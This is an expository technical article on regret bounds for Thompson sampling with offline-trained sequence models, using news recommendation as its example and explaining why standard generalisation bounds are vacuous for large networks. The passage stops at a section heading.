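# Whether predictive models trained on past tasks can be trusted on new decision tasks, and why scaling laws are used instead of generalisation bounds

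## The question and the terms it needs

Many computer systems use predictions to make decisions. An engineer trains a model on records of past problems, and a program uses the model's predictions to choose actions in a new problem. The decisions can only be as good as the predictions in the new problem, but nearly all the evidence of their accuracy comes from past problems.

News recommendation is a simple example of the difficulty. It is the main example in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) and *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Each day a news site publishes new articles. Nobody has clicked on them yet (a "cold start"), but the site has their text and the click records of thousands of earlier articles. A neural network trained on those records predicts from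 a headline how likely a visitor is to click. The program shows each visitor an article, records whether they click, and adjusts its predictions. The next day it starts again with new articles.

### Tasks and sequence models

One such day is a *task*, a self-contained decision problem with its own unknown outcome rates. Cai and colleagues describe a task as prior information $Z$, here the text of the articles, together with a table. The table has a row for each article $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ and a column for each of $T$ visitors. The entry $Y_t^{(a)}$ is 1 if visitor $t$ would click on article $a$ when shown it, and 0 otherwise. Each visitor reveals only one entry in their column. Zhang and colleagues add facts about each visitor, so the best article may differ from person to person.

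Both papers assume that every task is drawn independently from one *task distribution*, written $p^*$. Nobody knows $p^*$. The site has only its past days, which are a sample from that distribution.

The predictor is a *sequence model*: given the prior information and the outcomes so far, it gives the probability of the next outcome. One of the models that Cai and colleagues train is simple enough to write down. A network reads the headline and produces two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the predicted click probability after some number of views is

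$$\frac{\alpha + \text{clicks}}{\alpha + \beta + \text{views}}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 48$, the prediction starts at 4%. If five of the first 50 visitors click, it rises to 7%. The network makes this adjustment by conditioning on the task's observations while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. Fitting the weights beforehand to stored records is called *offline training*.

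The program still needs a rule for turning predictions into choices. If it always shows the article with the highest predicted click rate, it may never collect the data that would show another is better. Cai and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with the probability, given current beliefs, that it is the best. For each article, the program draws the next outcome from the sequence model, feeds it back in as if it were real, and repeats until the article's row is full. It shows the visitor the article with the highest average in the completed table, then discards the invented entries and repeats the procedure for the next visitor. An article about which little is known will have the highest average in some of these tables, so it will sometimes be shown.

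### Log-loss, excess loss and regret

The usual score for a probability forecast is the *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that a visitor will click. If the visitor clicks, the log-loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms; with base 2 the unit is bits). If the visitor does not click, it is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ nats. When one visitor in ten clicks, the average log-loss is about 0.325 nats, and no other constant prediction gives a lower average.

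If the true rate drops to 5% and the prediction stays at 10%, the average loss falls to 0.215 nats, although the prediction is now twice the true rate. The loss falls because outcomes are easier to predict on average when clicks are rarer. The lowest achievable loss falls further, to 0.199 nats. The difference of about 0.017 nats is the *excess loss*, which is the model's expected log-loss minus that of the true distribution.

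For a whole row of the table, Cai and colleagues add up the log-loss over all $T$ outcomes:

$$\ell(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \hat p\left(Y_t \mid Z, Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1}\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat p$ is the trained model, and the expectation is over articles from the true distribution. The excess loss $\ell(\hat p) - \ell(p^*)$ equals the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

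The sum over the row matters because a model can be perfect on the first outcome and useless afterwards. Cai and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands on the same side, where nobody knows which side until the first toss. A model that treats it as an ordinary fair coin gives the right probability, one half, for that first toss. It still gives one half on every later toss, when the outcome is certain, and so has an excess loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats each time. Over 500 tosses this adds up to about 346 nats.

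Real click data have the opposite problem, because poor models can score well on them. The Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), from which Cai and colleagues build their news experiment, records six weeks of behaviour by a million users of MSN News in the autumn of 2019. *User recommendation system based on MIND dataset* (2022) reports 15,777,377 lists of articles shown and 24,155,470 clicks, or about 1.5 clicks per list. The average list held 37 articles in the part of the data that *Do you MIND?* (2023) analyses. Together, these figures give a click rate of roughly 4%, which is only an estimate because they do not cover quite the same records.

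A model can have a log-loss close to the minimum and still be worthless for choosing between articles. Suppose that half the articles have a true click rate of 2% and half a rate of 6%, and that the headline reveals which is which. A model that predicted 4% for every article would have a log-loss of about 0.168 nats per prediction, against 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. The best possible loss is 0.163 nats, so the 4% model is only about 3% above the minimum. But a program that relied on it, and never adjusted, would collect clicks at 4% when 6% was available, losing a third of them. Over 500 visitors, the excess log-loss adds up to 2.7 nats per article.

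To speed up learning, Cai and colleagues shift the click rates in their experiment to centre on 50%, keeping the order of the articles. The same shift would turn the 2% and 6% of this example into 36% and 64% and raise the constant model's excess loss about sevenfold. Their results therefore come from training on a much clearer signal than raw clicks would give.

Excess loss is also hard to measure. An engineer can estimate $\ell(\hat p)$ by testing the model on new records, but $\ell(p^*)$ is unknown outside simulations. A model with a measured loss of 0.168 nats could therefore be nearly perfect, or it could miss everything that matters for the decision.

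*Regret* measures the decisions themselves. It is the average reward lost per decision compared with always taking the action that was best in hindsight, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the day's best article would have drawn 30 clicks from 500 visitors and the program's choices drew 22, the regret for that day is 8/500, or 0.016. Cai and colleagues average regret over tasks from $p^*$. Zhang and colleagues consider visitors who differ from one another, and compare instead with the best-fitting rule for matching articles to visitors, chosen from a class of rules set by the designer.

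### From training to good decisions

Training directly optimises only one quantity, the loss on the stored records. Three more quantities link that loss to the quality of a day's recommendations, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

1. Loss on the training records. The network may be too simple to fit the records, or the training procedure may stop at a poor fit. The records may also mislead. A site knows how visitors responded only to the articles it showed them, and if its old system showed sports stories mainly to sports fans, the records overstate how much everyone else likes sport. Zhang and colleagues get round incomplete records by resampling, on the assumption that past choices were random. Cai and colleagues list limited and partly confounded records among the open challenges.

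2. Expected loss on fresh tasks from the same distribution. A network can memorise which old headlines did well without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The *generalisation gap* is the expected loss on fresh data from the same distribution minus the loss on the training data. What counts here is largely the number of articles, since a thousand more clicks on one headline teach the network little about the next headline. Cai and colleagues train on 9,122 articles. A *generalisation bound* is a proved upper limit on the gap that holds with a stated probability, and it is *vacuous* if it is no better than what is known without it, as with a guarantee that an error rate is below 150%.

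3. Expected loss on the tasks actually met. The days on which a site uses its model may not resemble the days in its records. A model trained on MIND's six weeks of 2019 would, by the following spring, have been choosing among headlines about a pandemic. The news experiment by Cai and colleagues could not have detected a failure of this kind, because they chose their 2,280 held-out articles at random and not by date.

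4. Quality of decisions. A good predictor can serve a bad rule. When Cai and colleagues ran several rules on one and the same trained model in a simulated task, drawing a single next outcome per article and picking the highest led to endless random exploration, while rules that simply followed the average prediction explored too little. With Thompson sampling the link is much firmer: both papers prove that a small excess loss on tasks from $p^*$ keeps regret low.

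### Two kinds of shift

The data a program is used on can differ in two ways from the data it was trained on, and the proofs cover only one of them.

Within a task, the program's own choices determine what it sees. If it underestimates an article at the start of the day, it seldom shows that article and so collects few of the clicks that would correct the mistake. The partial rows it works from are therefore not a random sample of the table. In other theories of sequential decisions, a mismatch like this multiplies the prediction error by a factor that can be large. Cai and colleagues prove that their setting needs no such multiplier, provided that outcomes are independent across articles and the order of visitors makes no difference. The program may still wrongly dismiss an article at the start and avoid it all day, and the part of their regret bound that comes from prediction error does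 not shrink as the day gets longer, but its size depends only on the ordinary offline excess loss.

*Task distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of past tasks and that of the tasks met in use. It comes from changes outside the program, in the news or in the readers. The proofs assume there is no shift, so their guarantees don't apply when there is one. Their excess loss is an average over $p^*$, and Cai and colleagues assume that the past records come from the same $p^*$. If tomorrow's articles come from a different distribution, the excess loss that matters is the one on that distribution, which may be high even if the excess loss on $p^*$ is low.

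### The step without a proof

Suppose there is no task distribution shift and the program uses Thompson sampling. Good decisions then depend on whether training makes the excess loss small, and neither paper proves that it does. Cai and colleagues say informally that they expect the excess loss to go to zero as the training data grow, as long as the class of models is flexible enough. This expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't specify a rate, so a site with three months of records can't use it to tell whether it has enough data.

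Directly after their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues decline to characterise when offline training can make the excess loss small. Doing so, they write, would involve "stringent and unrealistic conditions derived from loose generalization bounds for neural networks". They point instead to empirical work on *scaling laws*, which are fitted curves relating a model's loss to its size, its data or the amount of computation used to train it, and cite a 2020 study of generative models by Henighan and colleagues. They argue that practitioners routinely solve such training problems in settings well beyond those that theory can explain, so a theory of decisions may as well start from a well-trained model.

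This argument has some merit, because a bound that permits any outcome doesn't help someone decide whether to switch a system on, while a curve through measured losses at least describes what networks have done. But the curve is weaker support than the theorem presented alongside it. A generalisation bound that is tight enough to be useful comes with a proof and a stated probability, whereas a scaling law is an extrapolation. A scaling law fitted to other kinds of data can't establish how many days of click records a news site needs. Zhang and colleagues list the amount of offline data needed to train a good sequence model among the questions for future work.

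## Proofs that good prediction gives good decisions

The theorems of Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use excess loss to set a limit on regret. For a site with ten articles and 500 visitors a day, that limit is useful only if the excess loss is no more than a few ten-thousandths of a nat per prediction.

### Why the program generates whole rows

Before each choice, the program fills in the whole table of outcomes and shows the article with the highest average. If the model is exactly right, the completed table is a random draw from the true distribution of tables given everything observed so far. This follows because, by the chain rule of probability, the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each conditional on the ones before it. Each article therefore has the highest average in the completed table with exactly the probability that it is the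 day's best, as Thompson sampling requires.

The previous section's two coins, one fair and one that always lands on the same unknown side, show why one invented outcome per article is not enough. Suppose that for each of 500 decisions the program can either toss the coin, earning 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or take a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Both coins have a one-half chance of heads on the first toss, but the right decisions differ. The program should never toss the fair coin, because it earns only 0.5 per toss on average. It should toss the fixed coin once, because there is a one-half chance that the coin always lands heads and will earn 1 on every later toss.

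A program that generates whole rows handles both cases. For the fair coin, the average of 500 invented tosses exceeds 0.6 about three times in a million, so the program nearly always takes the certain reward. For the fixed coin, the invented row is all heads or all tails, so the program tosses the coin with probability one half at each decision until it has seen one real toss, which shows which side the coin always lands on.

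If the program generates only the next toss, it gets heads half the time with either coin, so it keeps tossing the fair coin in half of all decisions and loses 0.05 per decision on average. If it instead averages many separate predictions of the next toss, it values either coin at 0.5 and never tosses. With the fixed coin, it then loses 0.4 per decision in half of all tasks, or 0.2 on average. Cai and colleagues observed both failures, endless exploration and too little exploration, in their simulation.

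### The two regret bounds

The main result of Cai and colleagues, their Corollary 7, limits the expected regret per decision, $\Delta$, of Thompson sampling with a trained model $\hat p$:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{2T}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}\left[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\right]}.$$

The left-hand square root comes from exploration and remains even with a perfect model, though it shrinks as the number of visitors $T$ grows. The right-hand square root is the penalty for imperfect prediction. It depends only on the number of articles and the excess loss over a whole row of $T$ outcomes.

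The regret from exploration can be reduced only to a limited extent. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that there are distributions of tasks on which every algorithm has a total regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$. So no decision rule can guarantee that regret per decision shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ on every distribution.

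Informative headlines can still lower the exploration term a good deal. Cai and colleagues prove a second version of it that counts mainly the articles with more than a $1/T$ chance of being the best, judging by their text. With 1,000 articles and 10,000 visitors, the basic formula gives 0.59, while the refined one gives 0.18 if the headlines leave only 20 serious candidates. The refined figure is lower because the program hardly ever shows the other 980 articles, which is sound as long as the model is right about them.

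Zhang and colleagues allow for differences between visitors. Their Theorem 1 reads

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{2T}} \;+\; \sqrt{2\left[\ell_{\text{all}}(\hat p)-\ell_{\text{all}}(p^*)\right]}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the choices that the best-fitting rule would make for the day's visitors, given the articles' text and the visitors' features. It measures how uncertain the right choices are when the day begins. If the text and features determined those choices, $H$ would be zero and there would be no loss from exploration. With two actions, $H$ is at most of the order of $d \ln T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the designer's class of rules, a standard measure of how many different patterns of choices the class can produce.

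The loss $\ell_{\text{all}}$ is summed over all the actions in a task, whereas Cai and colleagues use the loss for one action's row. This matters when putting a measured loss into the formulas. If each of ten rows has an excess loss of $e$, the excess in Theorem 1 is $10e$ and the penalty is $\sqrt{20e}$, twice the $\sqrt{5e}$ given by Corollary 7.

### How the proof works

The proof by Cai and colleagues starts by treating the trained model $\hat p$ as a simulator. The headlines are real, a program chooses the articles, and every visitor's response is drawn from $\hat p$. Since $\hat p$ is correct by construction in this simulator, a program that generates its tables from $\hat p$ does correct Thompson sampling there.

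For correct Thompson sampling, Cai and colleagues use an argument that Russo and Van Roy published in 2016. Any decision with an expected loss of reward also has an expected gain of information about which article is best. The square of the expected loss is at most $|\mathcal{A}|/2$ times the expected information gain, in nats. Identifying the best of $|\mathcal{A}|$ articles takes at most $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ nats, which limits how much reward the program can lose before it does so. The total loss is largest when it is spread evenly over $T$ decisions, and this worst case gives the limit on reward lost to exploration.

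The proof must still get from the simulator to the real site. The program's influence on its own data might seem to be a problem here, because the excess loss is an average over complete rows read from left to right, while the program observes scattered entries that it has selected itself.

Imagine that the whole table is eventually uncovered, with the program's choices deciding which entries come first. Compare the probability of the resulting record in the real world with its probability in the simulator. The record consists of choices and outcomes. The same program makes the choices in both worlds, and it responds in the same way to the same history, so the probabilities of the choices cancel in the ratio. Only the outcomes are left. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two worlds is then a sum of one term for each entry, measuring how far the model's prediction of that entry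 is from the true one. Since the order of visitors makes no difference under $p^*$, each row contributes the same total in whatever order the program uncovers it, and that total is the ordinary excess loss:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\text{real table}\,\|\,\text{simulated table}\right)=|\mathcal{A}|\left[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\right].$$

A program that wrongly neglects an article can't make this sum any larger, because the sum already includes the whole of the neglected row.

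The last step uses the divergence to bound regret. Pinsker's inequality implies that if two distributions have a KL divergence of $D$, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Regret per decision lies between 0 and 1, so real regret exceeds simulated regret by at most the prediction penalty. This holds for any decision rule, so an engineer with an accurate enough model could compare rules in simulation before using one on visitors.

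The constant needs a small correction because regret on a single table can be negative. For example, if one article would attract only the first visitor and another only the second, a program that happens to show them in that order gets two clicks, while showing either article to both visitors would get only one. Allowing for negative regret at most doubles the penalty, and with that doubling the result has the same constant as the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

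### How small the excess loss has to be

With ten articles and 500 visitors, the exploration term is $\sqrt{10 \ln 10/1000}$, or about 0.15. The prediction penalty is $\sqrt{5e}$, where $e$ is the excess loss per row of 500 outcomes. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous unless the penalty is below 1. This requires an excess loss under 0.2 nats per row, or 0.0004 nats per outcome. With the constant from Zhang and colleagues, the per-outcome threshold is 0.0001 nats.

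Meeting these thresholds only makes the guarantee better than nothing. To keep the penalty to at most 0.1, a site would need an excess loss of no more than 0.002 nats per row, or four millionths of a nat per outcome. This is demanding because the penalty is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so cutting the penalty to a tenth means cutting the excess loss to a hundredth.

For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats per outcome, and 0.0004 nats is about 0.06% of that. The model in the previous section that predicted a 4% click rate for every headline had an excess loss of 2.7 nats per row, so its penalty would be about 3.7.

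A much more sensible model does hardly better. Suppose articles' click rates follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 48$, so most are below 10%. A model that starts each day by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely has an excess loss of up to 2.35 nats per row. The penalty can then reach 3.4, even though this model updates correctly on every click and will find the best article given enough visitors.

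The exploration term in the guarantee is also a problem with raw click data. If the best article draws six clicks per hundred visitors, no program can have an expected regret above about 0.06, so a guarantee of 0.15 is uninformative even with a perfect model. For ten articles, the exploration term falls below 0.06 only after about 3,200 visitors, and reaches 0.01 after about 115,000.

The programs still had low regret in both papers' experiments. But a theorem that guarantees nothing at realistic values can't justify confidence in a particular system. Its practical use is to show engineers which quantity to reduce, and to rule out the possibility that a program's own choices magnify its prediction errors without limit.

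### What the theorems assume

Both papers rule out task distribution shift and assume that outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the order of the visitors leaves the probabilities unchanged. A story that goes stale by the evening violates this. The assumption applies only to the real outcomes, so the trained model's predictions may still depend on order. Correct Thompson sampling has a regret bound even without exchangeability. Cai and colleagues need exchangeability so that the training loss, which is computed along each row from left to right, still applies when the program uncovers the row in a different order.

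Both papers also assume that actions are independent. Once the program has read the headlines, clicks on one article must carry no information about clicks on another. Two reports of the same football match would probably violate this assumption, since strong interest in one suggests interest in the other. Zhang and colleagues require independence only after taking visitors' features into account, but they also assume that the program knows how those features are distributed and that earlier outcomes do not affect who arrives next.

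The guarantees also apply to average regret over tasks, so they can permit a high regret on an individual task. For example, a program with a regret of 0.01 on 99 days and 0.9 on the hundredth has an average regret of about 0.019.

### Why the penalty does not fade

In ordinary statistics, a poor starting assumption matters less as data accumulate. The prediction penalty does not tend to shrink in this way, because it depends on $T$ only through the excess loss. Cai and colleagues give an example showing that this effect is real and not just the result of a loose bound in the proof.

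Each article is labelled safe or risky with equal probability. Safe articles have a click rate of 50%. Risky articles have a click rate of 75% or 25%, also with equal probability. The trained model predicts the click rate of safe articles correctly, but it assigns a probability of only $1/T^2$ to a risky article having the high rate, where $T$ is the number of visitors. With 500 visitors, that probability is one in 250,000.

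A program using this model almost never draws a high rate for a risky article when it fills in its table. It shows a safe article whenever there is one, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the model. With ten articles, the chance that it tries a risky one during the day is about 2% at most, yet on 94% of days at least one of the ten has a click rate of 75%. The program loses about 0.24 clicks per visitor.

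The excess loss in this example is at most 2.8 nats per row, or 0.0055 nats per outcome. If the day had a million visitors and the model again gave the high rate a chance of $1/T^2$, the excess would be at most 6.6 nats per row. That is less than 0.00001 nats per outcome, yet the program would still lose about a quarter of a click per visitor. A disastrous error can therefore add a seemingly negligible loss per outcome, because the model makes the error once, at the start of the row, and its loss is averaged over every outcome that follows.

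The example depends on a model that gets worse as the day gets longer. If the model gave risky articles a fixed 1% chance of the high rate, the program would try one now and then, and with enough visitors it would find the good ones. For any single model that gives the truth some probability, regret can still fade in the long run. But the example rules out a guarantee that regret fades at a known rate for all models with a given excess loss per outcome.

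### Starting from the wrong prior

Earlier work studied a simpler form of this problem, in which the program starts with the wrong *prior* (its initial probability distribution over click rates) but updates it correctly.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, consider two actions and two possible descriptions of the world, one of them true. If the prior gives the true description a probability $p$, the total regret over $T$ decisions is at most of the order of $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small. They also construct a case in which the regret reaches this order. One action gives an average reward of one half under both descriptions, so choosing it reveals nothing about which is true. The other gives slightly more than one half under the true description and slightly less under the false one. Thompson sampling chooses this second action with probability $p$ at first,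 so it gathers evidence more slowly when the prior gives the true description a lower probability. A prior of 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 2 raises the worst-case regret about fivefold.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves the most general result. It measures the error in the prior by its total variation distance $\varepsilon$ from the true prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to any event. Over $H$ decisions with average rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most $2H^2\varepsilon$ less in total than it would with the true prior.

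At each decision, the wrong prior changes the program's choice with a probability of at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so the chance of any divergence over the whole task is at most $2H\varepsilon$. A divergence can lose at most $H$, the entire reward, so the expected loss is at most $2H^2\varepsilon$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence on $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case, but their example needs far more actions than decisions and an $\varepsilon$ far below $1/H$. This rate can't hold for larger errors, because no program can lose more than $H$ in total.

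The limit per decision is $2H\varepsilon$. With 500 visitors this is $1000\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is vacuous unless the prior is accurate to within 0.001. Cai and colleagues point out that their own penalty for a wrong prior does not grow with the number of decisions. However, the two results measure error differently. Suppose that under the true prior, one in 10,000 tasks is of a kind to which the program's prior gives no probability. The total variation distance between the priors can then be as low as 0.0001, in which case the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues limits the loss to 0.1 per decision. The KL divergence is infinite, so the corresponding bound from Cai and colleagues gives no limit. When the KL divergence is small, their bound is far better.

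Simchowitz and colleagues also prove something that neither of the later papers attempts, namely that learning from past tasks will make the prior accurate. They do so for simple families of priors. When rewards are binary and each action's rate has its own Beta prior, a program can estimate the priors to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$\frac{C\,|\mathcal{A}|^2\,\ln(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

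past tasks, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the true priors. So the missing step does have a proof when the designer knows the form of the answer and only a few numbers are left to estimate. The amount of data is another matter. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per decision with ten actions, 500 decisions and 95% probability, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.0001, and the formula gives about 53 billion past tasks multiplied by $C$. In a simulation with six actions, ten decisions per task and a different family of priors, 5,000 exploratory tasks were enough to come close to the performance of the correct prior. A neural network that reads headlines has no such short list of numbers to estimate, so this proof does not extend to it.

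### Coverage instead of average loss

The safe-and-risky model and the model that starts from a uniform prior have similar excess losses, up to 2.8 and 2.35 nats per row, but only one of them ever corrects its mistake. Excess loss is an average, so a few enormous errors can produce the same excess loss as many mild ones.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism in a study of language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then train it further on particular tasks. Chen and colleagues ask whether the prediction loss from the first stage, also called cross-entropy, indicates how well the second will go. They use *best-of-$N$* sampling as a stand-in for the second stage, where the model produces $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best one.

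Here the model only has to give good answers enough probability that one of them turns up in $N$ attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring the *coverage profile*, which is the probability that an answer $y$ from the true distribution $\pi$ is one that the model $\hat\pi$ underrates by a factor of $N$ or more:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

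where $x$ is the prompt. Lower values are better. They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed.

Excess loss gives a bound on coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\ln(N/e)$, but this bound is often too loose to be useful. Using it to guarantee a success rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible takes roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$ attempts. With a divergence of 5 nats and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The divergence for a whole answer also tends to grow with the answer's length. Chen and colleagues describe a simple class of models where, after training on $n$ sequences of length $H$, any learner restricted to that class has at least a one-in-four chance of a divergence of at least $H/4n$.

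Their experiments on a graph-reasoning task show the same separation between divergence and coverage. The divergence after training increased in proportion to sequence length, while coverage was about the same for all three lengths they tried. During training, divergence fell steadily but coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted success better than divergence did.

Coverage can also be easier to learn. If an event is too rare to appear in the training data and the fitted model gives it a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, but coverage worsens only by the event's small probability. Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for the model in a given class that best fits the training data. Their bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ falls as the number of training sequences grows and, unlike bounds on KL divergence, does not explicitly depend on sequence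 length. Their main assumption is that the class contains the true distribution, which nobody can check for headlines and clicks.

The coverage profile distinguishes the two models, although their excess losses are similar. The uniform-prior model never underestimates the probability of a click sequence by more than a factor of about 18, so its $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is zero. The safe-and-risky model underestimates the probability of every sequence from a good risky article by a factor of about 125,000. A quarter of all articles are good risky ones, so its $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is about a quarter.

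However, no theorem in these papers links regret to coverage, and coverage can't simply replace excess loss in the regret theorems. Best-of-$N$ relies on a checker that compares many attempts at the same problem, but a news site can't show one visitor a thousand articles and count only the best response. Thompson sampling also needs roughly correct probabilities throughout, but errors smaller than a factor of $N$ don't affect coverage.

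### Models that predict the best action

A network can also learn to predict the best action directly. Cai and colleagues describe the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, as working this way. Each training example pairs a partial history of a past task with the action that was best in that task. Predicting the probability that each action is best, given the history, minimises log-loss. If the network predicts these probabilities exactly, drawing an action from them is Thompson sampling.

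This approach takes much less computation to run. With ten articles and 500 visitors, a program that fills in the whole table for every visitor makes more than two million draws in a day, while an action-predicting model makes one prediction per visitor. However, training the model requires the best action in each past task, or at least a good estimate of it.

The guarantee is harder to transfer from training to use when the model's output is itself the choice. In the proof by Cai and colleagues, the probabilities of the program's choices cancel because the same program acts in the real world and in the simulator. They do not cancel when the model makes the choices, because an error in the model then changes the choices. The training histories come from whatever rule collected the data, and the histories in use come from the model's own actions. Suppose the model errs mainly on histories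 in which an article failed with its first three visitors and was then dropped. If these make up 1% of the training histories and 20% of those in use, the errors count twenty times as heavily in use as in training. A standard proof has to include a factor for this mismatch.

Cai and colleagues conjecture that their bound avoids such a factor because their method predicts outcomes rather than actions. Even if they are right about the bound, that does not settle which kind of model performs better. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which models that predicted rewards did better than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, but they leave the wider comparison to future work.

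## Why standard generalisation bounds say nothing about large networks

The regret theorems require an excess loss of at most a few ten-thousandths of a nat per prediction. Training lowers the loss on past articles, so a proof that the loss on new articles will also be low has to bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two losses. Statisticians have had methods for this since the 1970s, but for a neural network of ordinary size, the standard ones give bounds far above any loss the network could have.

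### The simplest bound

Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and score it on $n$ independent examples with a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\hat L$ be its average loss on those examples and $L$ its expected loss on a new one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is too low by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\left[L-\hat L\ge\varepsilon\right]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

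With 10,000 examples, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is at most $e^{-8}$, or about one in 3,000.

This doesn't cover a trained model, because training selects the model for its low loss on these same examples. Suppose a million models guess at random whether each of 20 articles will do better than the median. About one of them will get all 20 right by luck, and a procedure that selects the best fit will choose that model. Its training error is zero, but its expected error on new articles is still 50%.

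The solution is to limit the chance that the average is too low for any model in the class. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the *union bound*. For a class of $M$ models, the chance is therefore at most $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit that holds for every model in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

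$$L-\hat L\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A computer stores a model as a string of bits, and $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ models. So $\ln M$ is at most $b\ln 2$, and

$$L-\hat L\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds for any training procedure, as long as the examples are independent, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer fixed the class of models in advance.

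### A text encoder and 10,000 articles

A text encoder with 66 million parameters is small by current standards. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 1.056 billion bits, so $b\ln 2$ is about 732 million. With 10,000 past articles, slightly more than Cai and colleagues had, the bound on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{732{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000}}\approx 191.$$

The loss can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. Accepting a higher risk that the bound fails doesn't help, since a $\delta$ of 5% adds only 3 to the 732 million. Storing each parameter in a single bit would lower the bound only to 48. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 37 billion article sequences, which a site publishing ten articles a day would need ten million years to collect.

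With 10,000 articles, the bound falls below 1 only for models that fit into about 28,850 bits, or 1,803 parameters, and below 0.1 only for models with 17 parameters or fewer.

Training fewer weights lowers the bound. Suppose the encoder has already been trained on other text and turns each headline into 768 numbers. The site trains only a final layer that converts these numbers into the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the simple click model. That layer has 1,538 weights, and the bound is 0.92. This is below 1, but a model with a training loss of 0.05 could still have an expected loss of 0.97.

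### Counting articles instead of clicks

Ten thousand articles with 500 visitors each provide five million outcomes, but using five million for $n$ would be a mistake. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and all the outcomes for one article depend on the same headline and underlying click rate. Even with $n$ set to five million, the bound would be 8.6, which is still vacuous.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a model that always predicts a 4% click rate. Suppose the true rates follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=48$. Measured over $n$ articles with $m$ visitors each, the model's average log-loss has a variance of

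$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{m}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of expected loss across articles, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of loss across visitors to the same article. For these click rates, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is 50 times $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$. With 500 visitors per article, differences between articles account for ten-elevenths of the total, and adding visitors doesn't reduce that part.

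The five million outcomes measure the loss about as precisely as 464,000 independent ones, or 46 per article. Even with unlimited visitors, an article's row of outcomes would be equivalent to only 51 independent ones. Each row is equivalent to even fewer when Cai and colleagues shift click rates towards 50%. With true rates of 36% and 64%, for example, a row is equivalent to at most 13 independent outcomes. The finite-class bound must hold even in the worst case, where all of an article's visitors respond alike and the whole row counts as one example.

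The site may have fewer than 10,000 independent examples. If articles published on the same day do well or badly together, each day counts as one independent example. At ten articles a day, the site has 1,000 examples, and the bound rises to about 605.

Because a sequence model's loss over a whole row includes the mistakes it makes while adapting to a new article, it needs no separate bound on the gap between its loss on visitors it has seen and its loss on those still to come. A method that fitted separate weights to each new article would need that further bound.

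### Log-loss has no upper limit

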